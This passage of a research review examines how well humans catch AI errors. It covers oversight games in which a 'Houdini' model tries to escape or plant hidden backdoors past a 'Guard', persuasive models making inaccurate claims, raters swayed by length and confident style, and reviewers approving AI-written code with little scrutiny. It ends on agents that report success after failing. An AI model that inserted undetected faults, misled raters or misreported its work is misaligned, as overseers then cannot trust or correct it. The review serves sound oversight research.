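*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) allows a more systematic comparison because it covers a wider range of models. It had language models play games in which one model, the "Guard", tried to catch or stop another, the "Houdini", which was prompted to deceive or escape. No people took part as judges or reviewers.

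The team gave each model separate ratings for its play as Guard and as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. The team then plotted these game ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected game ratings to stay flat while models are too weak to understand the game, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once models play as well as the game allows.

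| Game | What the Guard must do | What greater ability changed | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the secret killer among them | Helped both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helped Guards, hardly affected debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Helped Houdinis much more than Guards | 10.0% |
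| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Helped Guards, hardly affected Houdinis | 9.4% |

The last column gives values calculated from the fitted lines, and the 400 points refer to general ability, not to ratings in the game. The Debate figure is little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the other games, a player who guessed would almost never win.

The calculations also allow for a chain of Guards, in which a trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the Guard for the next model. Every step has to succeed. Suppose Guards would win ten games out of eleven against Houdinis of the same general ability, a lead of 400 rating points, and both sides' ratings rise one for one with ability. A Guard facing a model 400 points stronger would then win half the time. If the gap were split into two equal steps, each Guard would have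 a 76% chance of winning, and both would win 58% of the time. Without the initial lead, splitting the gap would reduce the chance of success from 9% to 6%. The table reports the best result across different numbers of steps.

These figures don't estimate how often a person would catch a strong model's mistakes, and Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability because they partly reflect what people like. The slopes are more informative. In games where Houdinis gain nothing from greater ability, a Guard who never improves does no worse as models get better. Human raters are more like that Guard than like a new model, so they would do worse as models improve in games like Backdoor Code, where Houdinis do gain from greater ability.

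But the faults in Backdoor Code did not become harder to notice as models got stronger. A Houdini had to insert a fault that passed the program's original tests, produced a wrong result on an input the Houdini chose, and went unnoticed by the Guard. Stronger models won more often because more of their faults worked, but their working faults were no more likely to deceive the Guard. This is the study's most direct evidence on errors and model strength, and it counts against the idea that stronger models always make subtler errors. The evidence is narrow, though. The programs were short, and Engels and colleagues say many of the faults would be obvious to people.

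### Persuasive models and inaccurate claims

Two large studies of persuasion by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities involved human participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models prompted to change the person's mind. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (correlation of 0.84).

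The team gave some of the models the same conversational training, so they differed mainly in size. Among these, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training raised persuasion by 1.8 percentage points. Larger models also made more accurate claims, so size did not make them more misleading.

Commercial models were less consistent because their developers had finished training them in different ways. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, while GPT-3.5's share was about 13 points lower, though it was released more than two years earlier. The newer of two GPT-4o versions, thought to be equal in size, was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Developers do not publish enough about this later training to show which changes caused the difference.

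The researchers also trained a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies, which resembles training on approval. Applied to models with the same conversational training, it raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Prompts that asked for facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with those prompts, compared with 78% with other prompts.

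Inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making more claims. When the team told one model to use made-up information, the model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the team controlled for the total number of claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI, but their results did not improve significantly. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

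The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so a person checking 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each, with no time left to reply.

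But changing someone's opinion differs from getting an error past a rater. A question such as whether to raise a tax has no verified correct answer, and a person who changes their mind after hearing good arguments has not made a mistake. A model could shift opinion by 10 points without making a false claim. One false claim among 37 may hardly affect how persuasive a conversation is, but one wrong step can invalidate a proof or break a program.

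The participants' task also differed from a rater's, because they gave their opinions and their impressions of the other speaker instead of judging particular claims. People who know they are looking for errors and have a source to check against should find more of them. The studies show that people do not reliably notice falsehoods when nobody asks them to look. They also suggest that a model can make checking harder by saying more, even if its individual errors are no subtler.

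### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tests the same raters on successive generations of models, and a short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does. Consultancy experiments have varied the strength of the adviser model, but they assign it an answer to defend, so they don't test errors the model makes on its own.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) comes close to testing this. It compares three generations of models as writers and as detectors. Even among the newest detectors, most mistook more of the newest models' text for human writing than of older models' text. But the detectors were models, not human raters, and they had to recognise machine-written text, not find mistakes in it.

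The missing study would have each rater judge answers from at least three generations of models to the same set of questions, in random order and without being told which model wrote each one. The time limit would be the same for every generation, and experts with no time limit or thorough tests would supply the gold labels. The order should be random because raters who see the models from oldest to newest, as in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot, might improve or tire along the way.

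Researchers would also have to show raters the same share of wrong answers from each generation of models. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues ran an experiment with 577 people in which an AI made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and people used it less after seeing more errors. If raters saw each model's natural error rate, they might approve a larger share of a new model's mistakes because they had learned to trust it, or because mistakes had become too rare to keep them alert. Both effects matter in practice, but neither shows that the mistakes themselves are harder to spot.

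The study would need to report two false-approval rates. The rate on all of each model's wrong answers would measure how often raters approve errors as the easy ones disappear. The rate on questions that every generation got wrong would come closer to showing whether a stronger model makes the same failure more convincing. To separate the effect of model strength from that of training on approval, the study should include models of different sizes with identical later training, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025, alongside the models that companies release.

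Researchers would need more questions to test each new generation as models become more accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in false approvals from 40% to 50%, they would need about 385 wrong answers per generation, even if every verdict were independent. Getting that many would take about 1,300 questions for a model that gets 30% wrong, but about 7,700 for one that gets 5% wrong.

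## How time limits and answer length affect error detection

A fair comparison between generations of models would give raters the same time for each, but any time limit makes raters miss some errors they would have found with more time. Developers can catch those errors by paying raters to work longer, but this doesn't help with errors that raters would miss however long they had.

### A simple model of the search

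As an illustration, suppose that an answer contains one error, and that a rater who has not yet found it has the same small chance of noticing it in every second. The longer the answer, the smaller that chance. If t is the time spent, L the length of the answer and k the reading effort per word, then

P(error found) = 1 − e^(−t / kL).

With 600 words and an effort of 0.3 seconds per word, kL is three minutes.

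| Length of answer | Chance of finding the error in 3 minutes | Time needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 600 words | 63% | 7 minutes |
| 1,200 words | 39% | 14 minutes |
| 2,400 words | 22% | 28 minutes |

A perfectly attentive rater who read every word once would have found the error after three minutes. The model gives a 63% chance because it assumes the rater reads haphazardly, looking at some parts twice and missing others. Each extra minute also helps less than the one before. With the short answer, the chance of finding the error rises from zero to 63% in the first three minutes, but only to 86% in the next three.

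Length matters less if longer answers also contain more errors. With m errors, the exponent becomes −mt/kL, so an answer four times as long with four errors is as easy to reject as the short one with a single error. Padding makes an answer with one small flaw harder to reject, like the answers that Kirchner and colleagues' deceptive prover learned to write.

The model leaves out prior knowledge. An accountant may go straight to the line in a budget that looks wrong, and a rater who already knows the answer to a question barely has to search. It also leaves out errors that no amount of reading reveals, such as a false claim that sounds true and has no source to check it against. If s is the share of such errors, the chance of finding an error becomes

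P(error found) = (1 − s)(1 − e^(−t / kL)).

Suppose raters find 44% of errors in the time they have. They might be able to find every error given enough time, or they might be unable to find 30% of errors and be catching 63% of the rest. Quadrupling the time would show which explanation is right, because detection would rise to 90% in the first case and only 69% in the second.

### Readers with 45 seconds and readers with no limit

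Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave some readers a time limit and others none when they built *QuALITY*, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. Timed readers could study a question and its four possible answers for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and another five to choose. They answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Untimed readers chose the gold answer 91.2% of the time.

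Some of the timed readers' correct answers were lucky guesses. If readers who didn't find the answer picked one of the four options at random, 48.2% correct means that about 31% found it, compared with 88% of untimed readers. The untimed figure is slightly inflated because those readers' votes helped decide the gold answer. In a separate check, three new readers voted on each question, and the majority was right 93.5% of the time.

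Time had a large effect here, but Pang and colleagues designed the task to produce one. They paid writers a bonus for questions that most timed readers got wrong and untimed readers got right. Easier questions would show a smaller gap. They also included some simple questions that a keyword search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line, and timed readers got 83.8% of those right. A model that quotes its source word for word therefore makes its answer much quicker to check, if the rater has the source.

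Timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% correct in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. After allowing for guesses, the share who found the answer rose from 19% to 45% with no extra time. Part of the gain may have come from the team dropping weaker readers after the early rounds. Even so, a developer who keeps the same raters and trains them may catch more errors without paying for longer sessions.

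Untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes for a passage with 20 questions, or about three minutes per question. A rater who judges only one answer still has to read the whole passage, which takes about 15 minutes on average at 250 words a minute.

The search model fits these figures badly when readers also see a persuasive answer. If 31% of readers find the answer in 40 seconds, the model predicts that 81% would find it in three minutes, and that readers choosing between two options would be wrong about 9% of the time. Wen and colleagues' readers, who had three minutes, misjudged more than 40% of answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. One measurement at 40 seconds is a weak basis for a prediction, and Pang and colleagues' readers had passed a reading test and practised the format. But Wen and colleagues' readers also saw a model's argument, often for the wrong option, which may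 have caused more of their errors than the time limit did.

### How long raters take in practice

Few studies report how long raters spend on each judgement. Some report only pay, which sets a rough upper limit on the time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give overall scores to a pair of answers and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than 1.4 minutes to score and less than 2.8 minutes to check. There seems to be no published measurement of how long voters on Chatbot Arena take.

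The experts OpenAI hired to judge office work are at the other extreme. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and asked people in the same occupation to compare work by models and human professionals without knowing which was which.

| Who judged | What they judged | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues' contractors | Two short video clips | 3–5 seconds |
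| Pang and colleagues' timed readers | One question on a long passage | 45 seconds |
| Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers | Two answers, overall quality | Under 1.4 minutes |
| Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers | Two answers, several kinds of error | Under 2.8 minutes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues' experts | Professional work, first grading of a task | 109 minutes |

Professionals estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, so a first review took 27% as long as doing the work. Leike estimated that reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes about one-eightieth as long as producing it. His reviewers and OpenAI's graders did different jobs, but the comparison suggests that checking is much faster than producing only when the checker accepts a shallow review.

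Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, even after more than an hour per comparison. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is about taste, because graders also considered style and layout. The study has no gold labels, so it cannot show how many errors the experts caught.

It does show why employers would want shorter reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model to do the task, reviews the result and redoes the work if the result is not good enough. If M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the professional would need and w the share of tasks on which graders prefer the model's work, the expected time is

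T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, M was about 4 minutes and w was 39%, so T is about 360 minutes, 44 fewer than the original 404. Cutting the review to ten minutes would raise the saving to about 143 minutes. The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises unsatisfactory work, so it has no penalty for a less careful review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which were roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures in their sample.

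### Confidence and length as shortcuts

Raters who run out of time still have to give a verdict, and they can base it on how the answer looks. In terms of the search model, if P is the chance that a rater finds the error and g the chance that the rater approves the answer on impression alone, then

false-approval rate = (1 − P)g.

A more polished style raises g, the chance that a rater who misses the error approves the answer. If g rises from 60% to 90%, the false-approval rate rises from 47% to 70% for a rater with a 22% chance of finding the error, but only from 6% to 9% for a rater with a 90% chance. Polish should therefore add the most false approvals when raters have the least time.

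To measure the effect of a confident style, Hosking and colleagues instructed five language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew it well. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers.

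| Style the models were told to use | Answers with factual errors, by the authors' check | Answers that crowdworkers marked as wrong | Most that crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

The last column assumes that crowdworkers never marked a correct answer as wrong and that the authors' sample was typical. In that sample, confident answers contained more errors (24.6% compared with 20.3%), yet crowdworkers marked fewer of those answers as wrong. The difference in error rates could easily be chance, since the sample had only about 60 answers per style, and the authors knew what they were looking for. But the fall in crowdworkers' detection is much larger than either problem would explain.

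The crowdworkers were paying attention, since they gave a lower score to an answer written for a different request more than 97% of the time when the team paired it with one that matched. They also tended to mark the misplaced answer as factually wrong, although its facts were no worse, which suggests that a bad first impression influenced their other judgements. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but each pair required 14 judgements, covering seven kinds of error in each answer, which left less than 12 seconds per judgement, including reading time.

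Hosking and colleagues did not vary the time or the pay, so their experiment cannot show whether a longer session would have removed the effect. They suggest trained annotators with better incentives as a partial remedy. Having such annotators rate the same answers would test whether they catch more of the errors.

Raters in the same study also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favour length, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examines the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. Because longer answers take longer to check, a preference for length can make later errors harder to find, even if length itself doesn't deceive raters.

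*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence that people rely on appearance. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, and tended to reward long, formally structured answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. On a question about passengers' rights when a bus is late, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but Gemini's answer was not correspondingly better.

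In the last round, the questions contained false premises, such as changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly said the charter did not exist, then listed changes to it anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, though all were academics who knew the purpose of the study. Oliveira and colleagues attribute such lapses to the burden of checking dense answers. The study had no comparison group and no record of time spent, and with only three evaluators it cannot show how common these lapses are.

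### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes, so a model can rank higher if users prefer long or heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran it, introduced a correction for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examines why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise.

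The Arena computes its scores with the same formula that reward models use. LMSYS added the differences in style to it:

P(voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each g is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. Arena, the site's current name, lists the features as the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. As a made-up example, suppose voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 points. If A's extra length is worth 0.30 points by the estimated weights, the corrected lead is 0.11, and A would win only about 53% of the time against an equally long answer.

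The ranking changed when LMSYS applied the correction. In 2025 the site extended the method to cover the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). Scale AI's competing leaderboard also corrects for the time a model takes to load its answer, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Scale AI has a commercial interest in its own ranking.

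The correction can remove only the effects of features that someone measured. The Arena's original list omits authoritative tone, which had the strongest effect on Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The correction may also remove too much, because some long answers win by including something useful. It adjusts a model's average score but doesn't identify the wrong answers that voters approved. A developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards the model for style.

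### The version of Llama 4 made for the Arena

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, people could not download that version. In fine print, Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality".

In a public statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the Arena's operators objected that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They changed their rules, added the public version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers voters saw. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the Llama 4 answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

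Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post putting it in 32nd place. This is good evidence that a developer who aims at voters' preferences can gain many places. It is weaker evidence about the effect of length and formatting, because Meta did not publish everything that differed between the two versions. The lower rank also does not mean that the public version made more mistakes. Checking the published answers for factual errors would show whether voters had preferred the Arena version's wrong answers or had only liked its conversational manner.

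### When errors become rare

Raters need enough time per answer to find errors, but they also have to stay alert through longer runs of correct answers as models improve. The low-prevalence effect, which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) measured in visual search, suggests raters will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

Suppose each answer takes three minutes to read, a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the share of its errors that raters miss rises from 10% to 30%. The miss rates are invented, but the increase is smaller than the one in visual search.

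| In 1,000 answers | 20% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 200 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 6 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 14 |
| Reading time per error caught | 17 minutes | 3.6 hours |

Users of the better model still receive fewer errors. The miss rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel a tenfold fall in the error rate, which is impossible if raters were already missing more than 10% of errors. The developer is worse off, because it pays for the same 50 hours of reading and gets 14 errors to learn from instead of 180.

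Boredom is one reason that raters might miss more. Another is that approving a doubtful answer becomes the better bet. Suppose each answer gives the rater an impression of how wrong it seems, which varies from answer to answer along a bell curve with a spread of 1. Wrong answers score d points higher than correct ones on average. If p is the share of wrong answers, a rater who wants as many correct verdicts as possible should reject everything above the threshold

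c = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d,

measured from the average impression of a correct answer. With d = 2, the best threshold misses 38% of errors when 20% of answers are wrong and 83% when 2% are wrong. The rater has lost no skill, and the evaluation error rate even falls from 11% to 2%. But the approval gap falls from 58 points to 17.

This explanation fits a result from Epping and colleagues, whose students became worse at recognising cancerous cells when those were rare. When 90% of the cells were cancerous, the students wrongly called more than half of the healthy ones cancerous. People seem to lean towards whichever answer is usually right. But the result does not rule out boredom, because students who stopped paying attention and gave their usual answer would produce the same pattern.

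The two explanations have different remedies. Rest or shorter sessions should help a bored rater. A rater who has moved the threshold needs an incentive to move it back. Under the formula, paying about 12 times as much for a caught error as for a correct approval would provide that incentive when 2% of answers are wrong. A developer could also deliberately add wrong answers. Adding 225 to every 1,000 real answers would bring the share of errors from 2% back to 20%, but raters would have to read 22.5% more answers. This would work only if the added errors resembled the real ones.

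A search found no experiment that varies the share of errors in AI answers and measures how many of the errors raters catch. Anthis and colleagues varied the share of errors but measured how much people used the AI, not how many errors they caught. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The study tested only one share of errors, so it cannot show whether experts would miss a larger share if only 2% of the ratings were wrong.

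An experiment with a 2% error rate would be expensive because raters would have to read 5,000 answers to see 100 errors. At three minutes per answer, that would take 250 hours, compared with 25 hours at a 20% error rate. Researchers could reduce the cost by telling raters how rare errors are and paying for a short session, but that would test the effect of raters' expectations without the long run of correct answers that might wear them down.

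## Reviewing large code changes and long agent runs

People who work with AI often have to check something much longer than the answers in these experiments, such as a code change that touches dozens of files or the log of an hour-long agent run. Most of the evidence on how they do this comes from software projects' records, which show who looked at a change and what they wrote about it, but not which errors they missed.

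### Code review before coding agents

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on how programmers review each other's pull requests, a practice that predates AI-written code. That research found that review demands a lot of attention, and that the size of a change, its spread across files and its presentation affect both the reviewer's workload and defect detection.

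Code reviews were often shallow even when people wrote all the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. According to Bodkin and colleagues, reviewers in another 2013 study said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and a 2014 study found that participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. Reviewers' attention therefore seems to have mattered for quality.

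### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months, using AI tools that the company paid for without limit. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

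The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The average pull request also grew by about a sixth, so each reviewer faced roughly 2.4 times as many lines. Under the search model from the previous section, a reviewer who used to find 63% of bugs would find only 34% if they spent the same hours on that much more code.

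Reviewers did not spread their hours evenly, however.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This largely fits the view that attention runs out, because the amount of detailed reviewing stayed the same as the work grew. But reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not prove that they read less of each change.

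Delays across all pull requests came back down because the company sent fewer of them through detailed human review and let AI approve some automatically. It did not find a way to speed up detailed review. Before output rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

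### Whether more bugs got through

If reviewers had started to approve more faulty code, the company should have had to undo or repair more of it, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. The share of pull requests that reviewers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, but the merge rate is weak evidence of quality because reviewers may have become less demanding. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose per developer but more slowly than pull requests, so they became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

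In the most careful check, He and colleagues recorded whether the author of each pull request merged after June 2025 opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within seven days. The baseline rate was 45.5%, and it was 5.3 percentage points higher after an AI-authored change. But people who use AI also open more pull requests of every kind. The team therefore ran a placebo test, making the same comparison for new features, which earlier bugs should not make more common. New features followed AI-authored changes 4.8 points more often. He and colleagues put the remaining difference in bug fixes at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Over fourteen days it was 0.6 points (p = 0.63).

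The test rules out a large rise in quick repairs. The p-value implies that the true seven-day difference could plausibly lie between about −1.8 and +2.4 points, so up to about two extra faulty changes in every hundred could have gone unnoticed. The records did not show which files each pull request changed, so many of the "fixes" may have been unrelated to the change before them. Bugs that a colleague repaired, or that surfaced a month later, would not have been counted.

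Another of the team's results looks less reassuring. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Some of the fixes may have repaired old bugs that developers never had time for, and others may have repaired bugs in the new code. The team did not have the company's records of reported bugs, so it could not tell the two kinds apart. It concluded that quality had not dropped suddenly, but it did not rule out a slower decline.

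In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, where bugs should be rarer. Such comparisons also miss bugs that nobody has noticed, because researchers usually identify a faulty change by tracing a later fix back to it.

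### How many AI-written changes people review

Estimates of how much AI-written code people review vary widely. Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on the code-sharing site GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI systems, and people helped review the remaining 16%.

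The 61% figure seems to depend largely on which projects agents contribute to, rather than on AI authorship. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The team also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, because it couldn't recognise silent approvals. By that rule, the share of pull requests with human review at He and colleagues' company would have fallen to 21%, not 68%.

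Bodkin and colleagues defined review differently. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review, and their data covered 224 organisations with AI projects and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Agarwal and colleagues counted any human review of merged changes in a sample of public projects.

| Source | What counts as review | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
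|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all popular projects | A recorded human comment | 16% | Not compared |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | A recorded human comment | 30% | 31% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Formal review by someone other than the author | About 72% | About 80% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Any human review | Near 86% | About 86% |

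Even the gap in Bodkin and colleagues' data disappears when every contributor has equal weight, so a minority of very active contributors probably causes it.

Accounts that submit the most code receive the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests, with at least 300 merged in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% two years later. In projects active throughout, the later rate was about 40%.

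The studies also disagree about the trend in human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged AI-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 this share had fallen close to the 14% that is normal for human-written changes. Teams may have trusted agents too readily at first and then become more careful. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time.

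One reason for the disagreement is that people can review code that their own agent wrote. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of AI-written changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written changes lacked an independent reader. Independent review is therefore more common for AI-written changes than for human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the developer did not write the code but chose the task and probably wants the change to go through.

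Some recorded reviews involve no person. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI system had reviewed, 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests found in the study. In most cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. A researcher who counts reviews without checking whether a person wrote them could mistake these for human oversight.

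### Comments per line and comments per change

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how many comments reviewers wrote for every thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026 the rate for AI-written changes was 36% of its level in early 2024, before coding agents were common. For changes with no sign of AI use, it was 46%. The researchers take the decline as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

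Reviewers may have written about as many comments as before. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. If the number of comments on a contributor's code had stayed the same, the rate per line would have fallen to 35% of its old level, almost exactly the figure for AI-written changes. The comparison is rough because it combines the median contributor's output with a rate for all reviewed code. But it is consistent with the company where reviewers kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. In both cases, people seem to have given the same attention to more code.

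Other studies found that AI-written changes attract more discussion. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and found that AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review when people reviewed AI-written code. He and colleagues found no such increase in rounds.

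These results are compatible, since comments per line can fall over the years for every kind of code while, in any given month, an AI-written change gets slightly more comments than a human-written one of the same size. It is less clear what the extra comments mean. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments by type and found that 26% of those on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes in the same projects. Their remaining category mixes detailed criticism with remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

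Reviewers say their effort depends on what comes with the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who did not reject changes merely because AI had written them. They wanted each change to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A correct change without these can take a long time to review, so a long discussion doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad.

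### Why comments do not measure errors found

Even if every comment identified a real bug, the number of comments would depend on how many bugs the code contained and what share of them reviewers found. In an invented example, reviewers find about 9% more bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code.

| In 100 changes | Human-written | AI-written, with weaker review | AI-written, with better review |
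|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs present | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Share found | 60% | 44% | 65% |
| Bugs found | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Bugs missed | 8 | 17 | 7 |

The last two columns have identical review records, but one team releases more than twice as many bugs as the other. Counting later fixes helps only with bugs that someone finds and traces to the right change.

An experimenter can separate the two causes by planting known bugs. If reviewers find m of s planted bugs and also report n real ones, the estimated number of real bugs is

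real bugs present ≈ n × s / m.

Suppose the team in the middle column had planted 50 bugs and reviewers found 22 of them. The 13 real bugs they found would then imply about 30 real bugs in total, so they would have missed about 17. This estimate is accurate only if planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. If the planted bugs are easier to find, the estimate of missed bugs will be too low. Reinserting real bugs that an earlier review missed would be a fairer test, particularly if some came from AI-written code.

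None of the studies of review records did this. A useful experiment would randomly assign reviewers to AI-written or human-written changes of the same size, and vary the size and the time allowed. It would need nearly 400 planted bugs on each side to detect a ten-point difference reliably, about as many errors as the missing comparison of model generations would need. Reviewers should also have their normal workload, since people who know they are being tested on finding bugs may read every line. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company tests whether its normal oversight would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage the company's research.

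### Agents that report success after failing

Code reviewers can read the finished code, but someone who gives an AI agent a task, such as changing a flight, may see only the agent's message reporting the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents report that they have completed a task when they have not, which it calls false success.

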